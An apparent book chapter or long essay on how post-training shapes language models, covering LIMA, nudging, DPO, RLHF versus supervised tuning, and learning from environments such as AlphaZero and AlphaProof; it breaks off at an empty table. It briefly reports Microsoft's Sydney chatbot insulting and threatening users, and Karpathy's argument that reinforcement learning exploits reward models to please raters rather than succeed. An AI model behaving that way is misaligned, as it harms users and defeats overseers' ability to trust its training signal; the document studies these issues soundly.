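InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. Its fine-tuning data can hardly explain this, because the contractors worked almost entirely in English and the data contained little code. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more French writing exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The contractors had taught InstructGPT to carry out requests, and it applied this to a language it had learned in pretraining. The transfer was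 incomplete, since the model often replied in English to requests in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting. Even without such prompting, GPT-3 answered one of their sample questions about code in roughly half of its attempts.

*LIMA* tested how far a developer could reduce the training data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 examples and used no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers were similar in style. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems.

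The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent. GPT-4 and Claude, Anthropic's model, still beat LIMA more often than they lost to it, so fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was not enough to match the best systems of the time. LIMA and DaVinci003 also had different base models, so the comparison between them does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The comparison with Alpaca avoids this problem, because Zhou and colleagues trained the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Workers tended to prefer LIMA, so the quality and variety of the examples mattered more than their number.

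All of this evidence concerns what people preferred. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) also measured accuracy. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3, a later Meta model, with 8 billion parameters, on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, the LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared their answers side by side, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24 per cent. A pleasant conversational style had outweighed correctness. Human raters might have noticed more of the mistakes, but the result is a reason not to treat preference scores as a measure of skill.

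Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 100 upwards. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. Accuracy followed a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. They conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

Their results refute the claim that a handful of examples is enough for every task. The results are weaker evidence that the model gained a new ability, because more examples may also make it more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. For one experiment, they wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama-3's pretraining data ended. The base model answered 8 per cent of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on question-answering data that contained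 nothing about the events, it answered 32 per cent correctly. The extra correct answers must have come from better use of what the model had already learned, including better guesses. In Interconnects, Lambert also interprets the gains from very large mathematics datasets as elicitation, because most of the improvement comes early in training.

### A few words from a smaller model

Another way to test the elicitation view is to leave the base model untrained and have a different model supply the manner of answering. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) does this with a large base model and a small fine-tuned one. The base model writes the answer until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, such as 40 per cent. The small model then adds one word, and the base model continues. The method relies on the observation that base models are most uncertain where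 fine-tuning would have changed the next token. The small model supplies about a tenth of the tokens.

One of their examples asks how many children missed out when 43 tried out for a basketball team and 26 were called back. On its own, the base model immediately gives the wrong answer. When the small model opens the answer with "Sure, I'd" and later adds "So, let's", the base model then works through the steps and reaches 17.

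On GSM8K, with no worked examples in the prompt, the results for three families of models were as follows:

| Large base model | Small fine-tuned model | Large model alone | Small model alone | Large model with nudging | Large model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 7 billion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 46.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemma-2, 27 billion | 2 billion | 6.7% | 63.8% | 74.6% | 85.4% |
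| OLMo, 7 billion | 1 billion | 18.8% | 10.2% | 24.2% | 14.1% |

The Llama-2 result is strong evidence for elicitation. The small model could solve only a quarter of the problems, so it can hardly have supplied the skill to solve nearly half of them. That skill came mostly from the large base model, which could not use it without prompting. With Gemma-2, the small model was already good at these problems, and nudging still fell 11 points short of fine-tuning the large model. Fine-tuning may have added something to the large model that a few words from the small one could not.

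The fine-tuned OLMo model solved fewer problems than its base model, and nudging solved more than either. Fei and colleagues found something similar in a task that describes people flipping or not flipping a coin and asks which side is up at the end. Large fine-tuned models tended to reply that the chance of tails was 50 per cent. Llama-2 scored 38.3 per cent after fine-tuning and 57.4 per cent with nudging. The forum post *RL capability gains might mostly come from better self-elicitation* proposes that reinforcement learning in general may work much as nudging does.

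### Measuring how much has to be added

"Superficial" is too vague a term to settle such cases. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a length. They ask for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \;=\; \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) \,:\, \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

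Here *T* is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's parameters, and *P*_θ is a program with access to them. The program's length, in bits, includes any prompt, training examples or new parameters it contains. If a short program reaches the target score, most of the information needed for the task was already in the model. No method can find the true minimum length, so the researchers built several kinds of programs and reported the shortest that worked.

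Some of the programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits, about as much storage as 90 words of plain text, enabled the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to solve 72.2 per cent of GSM8K problems. Unaided, the base models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. The gains depended on pretraining. With the smaller Olmo3-7B, no program got above 1.1 per cent when the model's parameters were still random, but the best reached 67.6 per cent after pretraining.

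Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared base models with their post-trained versions. The Olmo3-7B base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. The researchers interpret this as post-training making accessible what the model had learned in pretraining.

Their figures for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, fit that interpretation less well. Post-training raised its best score on GSM8K from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent, so it did more than make the same score easier to reach. The base model also needed a program of about 50 billion bits to reach even 58.4 per cent. That is about 17 bits per parameter, enough to store a complete new set of parameters, and adding that much information is not elicitation in any ordinary sense. Both models' post-training data included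 the benchmark's training problems, which may explain part of the improvement. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it cannot isolate the contribution of human feedback.

### Abilities that users could not reach

A user cannot benefit from an ability that appears only under expert prompting. The prompts behind GPT-4's exam results contained solved questions in the right format, with explanations, which a person who needs help with a problem seldom has. Even when GPT-3's prompt contained hand-picked examples, raters preferred InstructGPT. If capability means usefulness, the gain from human feedback is just as large even if the model already had the underlying abilities. *LIMA* is evidence about capability only in this sense, because its main tests measured people's preferences.

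Benchmark accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. The GPT-4 exams are good evidence that human feedback added little once worked examples had set the format, and the InstructGPT results show that it could even lower scores. TruthfulQA is the clearest exception. Nudging and the short programs show that very little added information can greatly improve accuracy, as the elicitation view predicts.

None of these experiments tested the range of problems a base model can solve at all by drawing many attempts and checking whether any was correct, as pass@k does. The evidence that the abilities were already there is therefore indirect. It is strong for school mathematics and exam questions, where a good prompt or a few borrowed words produced correct answers from an untuned model. It is much weaker for tasks that base models fail even with good prompts, and the claim that pretraining sets an absolute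 ceiling depends on those tasks.

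## Whether ranking answers taught more than copying written ones

InstructGPT's training combined instruction data, answers written by people for the training, and reinforcement learning on people's rankings of answers. Comparing it with GPT-3 measures only their combined effect. The reinforcement learning stage is worth examining separately because environmental training keeps it but takes the score from the environment instead of from people's rankings.

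### From prompts to rankings

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the choice of instruction data mattered. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of public language tasks with a written instruction added to each task. Both models learned from about a million examples, compared with 13,000 demonstrations for the first stage of InstructGPT. The table shows how often raters preferred one model to another of the same size on customers' prompts.

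| Model | Preferred to the demonstration-trained model | InstructGPT preferred to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | – | 71% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 26.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations | – | 73.4% |
| InstructGPT (demonstrations, then rankings) | 73.4% | – |

Raters also scored each output from 1 to 7. On that scale, the FLAN and T0 models did about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt and worse than the demonstration-trained model. Training on a million examples improved the scores roughly as much as having two researchers spend an hour each writing prompts.

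Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the choice of tasks. Public collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The collections also had less varied inputs. The result is good evidence that instruction data must resemble what users ask for. It does not show that people must write the answers, because the demonstrations differed from FLAN and T0 in their prompts as well as their authors.

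Raters preferred InstructGPT, which was trained on both demonstrations and rankings, to the model trained on demonstrations alone 73.4 per cent of the time, plus or minus 2 points. In the reward-model formula, that corresponds to a score difference of about 1.0, compared with 1.7 between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so the ranking stage would account for more than half of the total gain. However, the percentages do not fit neatly on one scale. InstructGPT beat the prompted GPT-3 no more often than it beat the demonstration-trained model, although the paper's other comparisons put the demonstration-trained model clearly ahead of the prompted GPT-3. It is therefore uncertain how much training on demonstrations improved on a good prompt.

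The gain from demonstrations to rankings is large, but the two stages did not have equal resources. The rankings covered more than twice as many prompts as the demonstrations. Contractors had also written most of the demonstration prompts, whereas the reinforcement learning stage used only customers' prompts, as the test did. Some of the 73.4 per cent may come from this closer match. The experiment does not show how well the model would have done if the contractors had spent the same hours writing more demonstrations for customers' prompts. On the other hand, the baseline had already benefited slightly from the rankings, because OpenAI used the reward model to choose which version of the demonstration-trained model to keep.

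### The same rankings without reinforcement learning

Rankings contain worse answers as well as better ones, and reinforcement learning also lets the model practise on answers of its own. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes it possible to separate these two explanations, because it trains on the rankings but involves no practice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the standard objective, which is the average reward minus a KL penalty. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

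$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives

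$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Only the difference between two answers' rewards matters for the ranking loss, and both answers have the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. The policy's own probabilities can then take the place of the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

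Here π_θ is the model in training, and *h* measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of the preferred answer, *y_w*, or the rejected one, *y_l*. At the start π_θ equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that a person prefers *y_w* is 50 per cent. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of *y_w* and halves that of *y_l*, the difference between the two values of *h* becomes 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, and the predicted chance rises to 67 per cent. The developer needs no separate reward model, and the model generates no text during training.

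Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected rankings for. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time.

They also fine-tuned a model on the preferred summaries alone, which hardly improved it. This is the most direct evidence that the rejected answers carry information. A preferred summary has many features, and only comparing it with a worse one indicates which of them people liked. But the test is limited because models had also written the preferred summaries, and copying a similar model may teach little. Excellent human-written summaries might have helped more.

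Training on bad answers also requires care. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The same study reports a much smaller advantage for reinforcement learning over supervised training than the InstructGPT paper did. Human judges preferred the PPO model's summaries to those of the supervised model it started from in only 57 per cent of 122 responses, too few to rule out that the two models were equally good. PPO is difficult to tune, and this version came from an open-source toolkit. Training on rankings evidently does not guarantee a gain as large as OpenAI's.

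### Why practice helps

DPO's win over PPO doesn't show that practice is unnecessary, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, removed most of those other differences by comparing offline and online versions of DPO. The offline version trained on the human rankings. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same rankings, had the policy write 25 summaries for each prompt, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. Both versions started from the same supervised model and used the same settings and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

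This is puzzling because all the reward model's information about people's preferences came from the rankings, so its scores for new summaries could not add any human judgment. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions, and training finds the exact optimum, both methods produce the same policy.

A common explanation is that the model learns from its own mistakes. In robotics, an agent that has copied only perfect runs has never seen how to recover from a mistake. This argument applies poorly to ordinary text generation, because a model cannot take back a token it has written. Swamy and colleagues also found that more practice alone did not help. When they nearly tripled the number of prompts for the online version, its win rate barely changed.

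In one of their experiments, the model's current mistakes may still have mattered. They replaced the human rankings with GPT-4o's rankings of summaries that the supervised model had written. Training on more summaries from that model gave no advantage over offline training, but training on summaries from a model that DPO had already improved raised the win rate. The reward model could apparently still detect faults in the better model's summaries, although it had been trained only on the weaker model's.

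Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. In their maze example, checking that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than choosing the right direction at every junction. A network that learns to judge has a simpler rule to learn, so it needs fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that satisfies this rule, while offline training must learn the complicated behaviour directly from the rankings.

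Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Reward models that scored each summary as a whole also predicted unseen preferences better than models that computed the score from the probabilities of individual tokens, as DPO does.

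The account also predicts that practice should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which involve almost no planning, and the online advantage shrank to about one point. It disappeared when they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a particular human-written summary. To judge by this measure, a network would have to know the reference summary, and then it could write it out.

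These predictions could have failed, but each result also has a simpler explanation. A two-word answer leaves little room for any method to improve, and a reward model without access to the reference text will give inaccurate scores, which would make practice useless regardless of why it usually helps. The theory also predicts that the gap should close with enough human rankings, but it stayed roughly constant at every amount of data available. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being too small.

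The people who supply the feedback may also find it easier to judge answers than to write them. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, give this as a reason to collect rankings on complex tasks, where people would struggle to write a full answer. Rankings also allow the model to do better than human writers, as Stiennon and colleagues' summariser did. Swamy and colleagues' experiments do not test this advantage, because both versions used the same human labels.

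### Facts the model does not know

Demonstrations may also teach a model to make things up. Suppose a contractor correctly answers a question about the date of an obscure battle, but the date appeared too rarely in the pretraining data, if at all, for the model to learn it. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write that date, but the model may learn only a habit that it applies to other questions, of giving a precise date whether or not it knows one. With rankings, the model writes the answers, so raters can mark down an invented date and prefer an admission of ignorance, provided they check.

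InstructGPT invented facts less often than GPT-3, but this result does not properly test the idea. It comes from tasks where the prompt supplies the facts, and it does not compare InstructGPT with the model trained only on demonstrations. On TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" when they were unsure. The models trained with reinforcement learning tended to withhold an answer where GPT-3 gave confident falsehoods, but this comparison also leaves out the effect of demonstrations alone. The mechanism is plausible, but it is still a conjecture that it explains how InstructGPT improved.

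### New situations

The best-known argument for reinforcement learning over copying comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They began with supervised fine-tuning of an 11-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal compute. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards. The table shows the results of these tests.

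| Task | What changed | Before | After more copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | Value of face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | Value of face cards | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Form of directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | Form of directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game, images | Colour of cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
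| Navigation, images | City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rewards came from automatic checks, so these results are about reinforcement learning in general, not human rankings. They also depended on supervised training. Without it, the base model rambled, the checker could not find an answer to score, and every run failed. Too much supervised training was equally harmful, because reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules afterward. The model also received the checker's comments and could try again. In the text card game, ten rounds of checking raised the score under the new rule by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 for a single round.

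The collapse from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent may be due more to the training data than to copying. Every example in a task stated the same rule, so a model could fit them all while ignoring that part of the prompt. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on its decision-making tasks once the examples had varied prompts and included step-by-step reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance in other domains first fell and then recovered as supervised training continued, so a short run can make copying look worse than it is. Training on checked, detailed solutions helped the model in new domains, although its safety deteriorated. The slogan in the title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too general, because it treats copying's poor generalisation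 from narrow examples as true of all copying.

For human rankings, the closest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also tested instruction-following models on unfamiliar kinds of request, including instructions with several steps. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning, especially when the test differed more from the training data. The demonstrations for the instruction-following models came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, so for that task supervised fine-tuning copied a machine's answers. Rafailov and colleagues also tried their Reddit summarisers on news articles. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time and PPO's 26 per cent, so the benefit of training on rankings in new situations does not seem to require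 the model to practise writing answers during training.

RLHF made outputs less varied. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. Outputs for the same prompt were much more alike after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, and outputs for different prompts were also more alike on some measures. This matters for fiction and brainstorming, and whenever a person or program picks the best of several attempts.

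The formula for the best policy explains why. Kirk and colleagues set β at 0.05. If one answer scores half a point more than another, people should prefer it about 62 per cent of the time. But the best policy under that penalty raises its probability relative to the other by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which turns a mild majority preference into a near-certainty. A reward that treats all correct answers alike leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. This may be why *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), a theoretical analysis, found that reinforcement learning leads to a balanced spread over answers. Supervised training also affects diversity, but *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that it affects different kinds of diversity than reward-based training does.

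### What made ChatGPT succeed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. In early 2023, Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on backflips and Atari games, published an essay on the impact of RLHF research. The essay started an argument among AI safety researchers about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. They cared because a technique developed for safety might have sped up the commercial race.

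Christiano's main critic held that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had added something like $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He compared two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 with supervised tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and judged the improvement modest. He gave more weight to the chat format and easy public access, and thought people had not noticed how good the underlying models had become.

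ChatGPT's base model was a stronger successor to GPT-3, so the critic was wrong that little else had changed. But Christiano's comparison did not isolate the effect of human feedback either. Other participants pointed out that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so that model had already learned from people's judgments. The comparison shows at most what reinforcement learning added to that earlier training, and OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models.

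The critic's better argument was that raters can mark down an offensive reply when they see one, whereas a company cannot easily write demonstrations that cover everything a chatbot should avoid saying. The critic's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. One participant guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models did not. Another participant suggested that RLHF improved good replies only modestly but helped more with avoiding bad ones. That fits the finding that rejected summaries carried information the preferred ones lacked, though nobody in the exchange had measured the effect in chatbots.

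Christiano has the stronger case on public attention. Developers had been able to use models tuned on human feedback through OpenAI's API since January 2022, but there was no comparable rush until anyone could chat with one for free. This is weak evidence about whether supervised training alone would have produced a product that OpenAI could safely leave open to everyone.

Lambert recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase in 2023, especially among open-model developers, who could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million that preference data cost. He adds that the companies that adopted RLHF early did better. Those companies could also afford larger base models and better demonstrations, so their success is weak evidence that the rankings themselves helped.

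## The case for rewards from the environment

RLHF trains a model on its own answers, but the score for each answer comes from a network that imitates human raters. Supporters of environmental feedback want to keep training models on their own answers, with measured results as the scores. They argue that these scores can reward ideas no rater would have recognised as good, and that a computer can collect millions of results.

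### From robots to a general programme

In their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues already treated environment feedback as a counterpart to RLHF, though for a narrower purpose. One aim was "affordance grounding", or teaching a language model which actions are possible in its surroundings. For example, a model may suggest wiping a table with a sponge without knowing whether the robot can reach one. Failed attempts provide that information.

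The survey also gives a practical reason for learning from environments. An environment returns feedback automatically, so a model can learn while acting. Developers usually collect human feedback in advance because people are not always available. But Wang and colleagues recommended direct scores from the environment only for tasks with a clear measure of success, such as shopping or arranging objects. They expected reward models to work better for general text generation.

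David Silver and Richard Sutton's essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is the best-known statement of the larger claim that environmental feedback should become the main source of further progress. Silver led DeepMind's work on the game-playing program AlphaZero, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

### Why human data might run out

Silver and Sutton first argue that developers have used most of the useful sources of human data in mathematics, coding and science, or soon will. A strong model learns little from text that is weaker than what it can already write, so the amount of useful text shrinks as models improve. They also say that progress from supervised learning on human data is "demonstrably slowing", but give no measurements. Their related point, that existing text cannot contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered, does not depend on measurements.

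Developers can have models generate more text, but Silver and Sutton expect a strong model to outgrow any fixed procedure for generating it. An agent's own experience has no such limit, because a better agent reaches harder situations. For example, a chess program that plays against itself faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves.

The argument against human feedback is that a rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call "prejudgement". If an expert scores a health assistant's advice just by reading it, a good but unfamiliar treatment may score badly, and the assistant will learn to avoid it. If the score depends instead on how the patient's health changes, the assistant can learn that the treatment works even though the expert would have rejected it.

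Silver and Sutton conclude that human feedback imposes an "impenetrable ceiling" and that agents trained on it cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The second claim is too strong, because OpenAI's 2020 summariser had already written better summaries than human writers. Human feedback limits agents to what raters can recognise as good, which matters most where a good idea looks wrong until someone tries it.

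An outcome can reward an unexpected idea only after the agent has tried it. If every attempt fails, every reward is the same and the agent has nothing to learn from. This happened when Chu and colleagues skipped supervised training. The argument is a good reason to want rewards from outcomes, but the agent still needs a starting point from which some attempts succeed.

### What Silver and Sutton mean by experience

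Silver and Sutton propose much more than replacing the reward model with a program. They want agents to operate in continuous **streams** of experience that last for months or years, whereas most assistants handle one conversation at a time and carry little over to the next. Over that time, a health assistant could follow a user's sleep and activity, adjust its advice, and accept a short-term setback for a long-term improvement.

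They also want **grounded actions and observations**. An agent would run code, operate a computer, point a telescope or control a laboratory robot, and observe what happens, rather than only exchange text with a user.

**Grounded rewards** come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as exam results, energy use or the measured strength of a new material. People can supply them too. Silver and Sutton would count a user's report that a cake tasted good, but not an expert's opinion of the recipe, because only the user's report measures a consequence.

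Finally, they expect agents to **reason in non-human terms**. Language models learn to reason step by step from human writing, and they may inherit its mistakes. An agent trained on the reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and it would have needed experiments to discover the error. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could build a world model, which predicts the effects of possible actions, and use it to plan.

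Much current training with verifiable rewards has only some of these features. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek-R1 as a success, but a model that is rewarded for matching stored answers to mathematics problems isn't learning from a continuous stream of experience or acting in the world. They also warn that training a model to match experts' answers can pass on the experts' errors. This risk is small in school mathematics, where the stored answers are nearly always right, and larger in medicine.

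### AlphaZero

Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience is AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained it to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without any human games (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). They trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random parameters.

For any position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a probability for every move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. During training, a search procedure ran 800 simulations before each move. It favoured moves that the network rated highly and that it had not yet explored much. How often the search visited each move then determined the move AlphaZero played. At the end of the game, the rules supplied the result, and training adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

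$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Here *z* is the actual result and *v* is the predicted one. The vector **p** contains the network's move probabilities, and **π** contains those from the search. The last term discourages large parameters θ, and *c* sets its weight. If the network predicts 0.2, a slight advantage, and the player loses, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second term trains the network to immediately choose the moves that the search found by looking ahead. As the network improves, so does the search it guides, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

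In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading program built on decades of human expertise, after four hours of training. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it discovered the twelve most popular human openings by itself. Silver and Sutton add that it found new strategies that changed how people play.

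People supplied the rules, a way of representing the board and moves, and a few settings based on typical game length and the usual number of legal moves. The result is very strong evidence that a system can exceed human skill without human examples when the rules are exact and the winner is clear. *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning in games, also stresses that one design mastered three games, whereas earlier programs needed a separate design for each.

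AlphaZero also shows how quickly automatic feedback can be produced. Its chess training used 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second, and each was scored automatically by the rules of chess. A person who spent one minute judging each game would need about 370 years of full-time work. A reward model can also give feedback quickly, but it only estimates what people want, which becomes a problem when training against it goes on for long.

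### Go with human raters

Karpathy (2024), in *RLHF is just barely RL*, illustrated this problem by imagining AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, trained with RLHF. People would choose the Go position they liked better from each of perhaps 100,000 pairs. A reward model would learn to imitate their choices, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

Karpathy gave two reasons why this would fail. People's impressions of a position can be wrong, so the program would learn to please them rather than to win. Worse, the reward model would give high scores to some bad positions unlike any it had learned from, and reinforcement learning would find them. Developers could add these positions to the training data, but the program would then find others. He argued that RLHF for language models has the same weakness and must stop after a few hundred or thousand steps,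 before the model learns to exploit the reward model.

AlphaZero also relies on a learned estimate of how good a position is, so using an imperfect network to judge positions is not a fatal flaw in itself. AlphaZero, though, keeps correcting its estimate against the results of finished games. Developers can update a reward model too, as Christiano and colleagues did, but those corrections still come from people's impressions.

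Karpathy nevertheless considered RLHF useful, partly because people can choose a good poem more easily than write one. But he argued that it could not produce the sustained improvement seen in Go. He also wrote in August 2024 that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. The obstacle was the lack of an objective reward for a summary, a joke or an answer to a vague question about installing software.

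### AlphaProof

Mathematical proof lies between a board game and these open-ended tasks. It covers a vast range of problems, but a computer can exactly check a proof written in a formal language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The resulting system, AlphaProof, proposes tactics, small programs that each advance a proof by one step. Lean runs each tactic and returns what remains to be proved. AlphaProof loses one point for each step, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

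Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof began with a great deal of human data. Its 3-billion-parameter network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of proofs that people had written in Lean.

Reinforcement learning also needed many problems to train on, because mathematics has no single starting point that leads to all of it, as chess does. Hubert and colleagues collected about a million problems in ordinary language and used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them into about 80 million formal statements. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand to begin training the translator.

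Many translations were wrong; in a test on 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator succeeded on 60 per cent. This did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt just as strictly. AlphaProof then trained on the proofs and disproofs it found. Human proofs from Mathlib made up 10 per cent of the training data throughout this stage.

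At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. Silver and Sutton credit the medal to AlphaProof alone, but AlphaGeometry 2 earned a quarter of the points.

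People translated the contest problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions then took two to three days, far longer than contestants have. In that time, AlphaProof trained on variants of the problem, many of them simpler, that Gemini had helped to generate. An agent learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, and training on variants is one way around this.

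AlphaProof's final performance came from reinforcement learning as well as human proofs. The fully trained version solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Versions from earlier in that training could not reach that level even with far more search. Silver and Sutton say AlphaProof trained on about 100,000 human proofs, then on a hundred million that it generated itself. These figures are hard to compare with those in the AlphaProof paper, which counts proof steps and problem statements.

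Although the checks took little compute, reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and translating the problems took about 100,000 more. Imitating the human proofs had taken about 10 TPU-days. Automatic checking removes the need for human scoring, but developers still need suitable problems and the compute to make enough attempts at them.

### How far the comparison with games holds

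Chess has features that most useful work lacks. The table compares it with formal proof and with the health assistant that Silver and Sutton propose.

| | Chess | Formal proof | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
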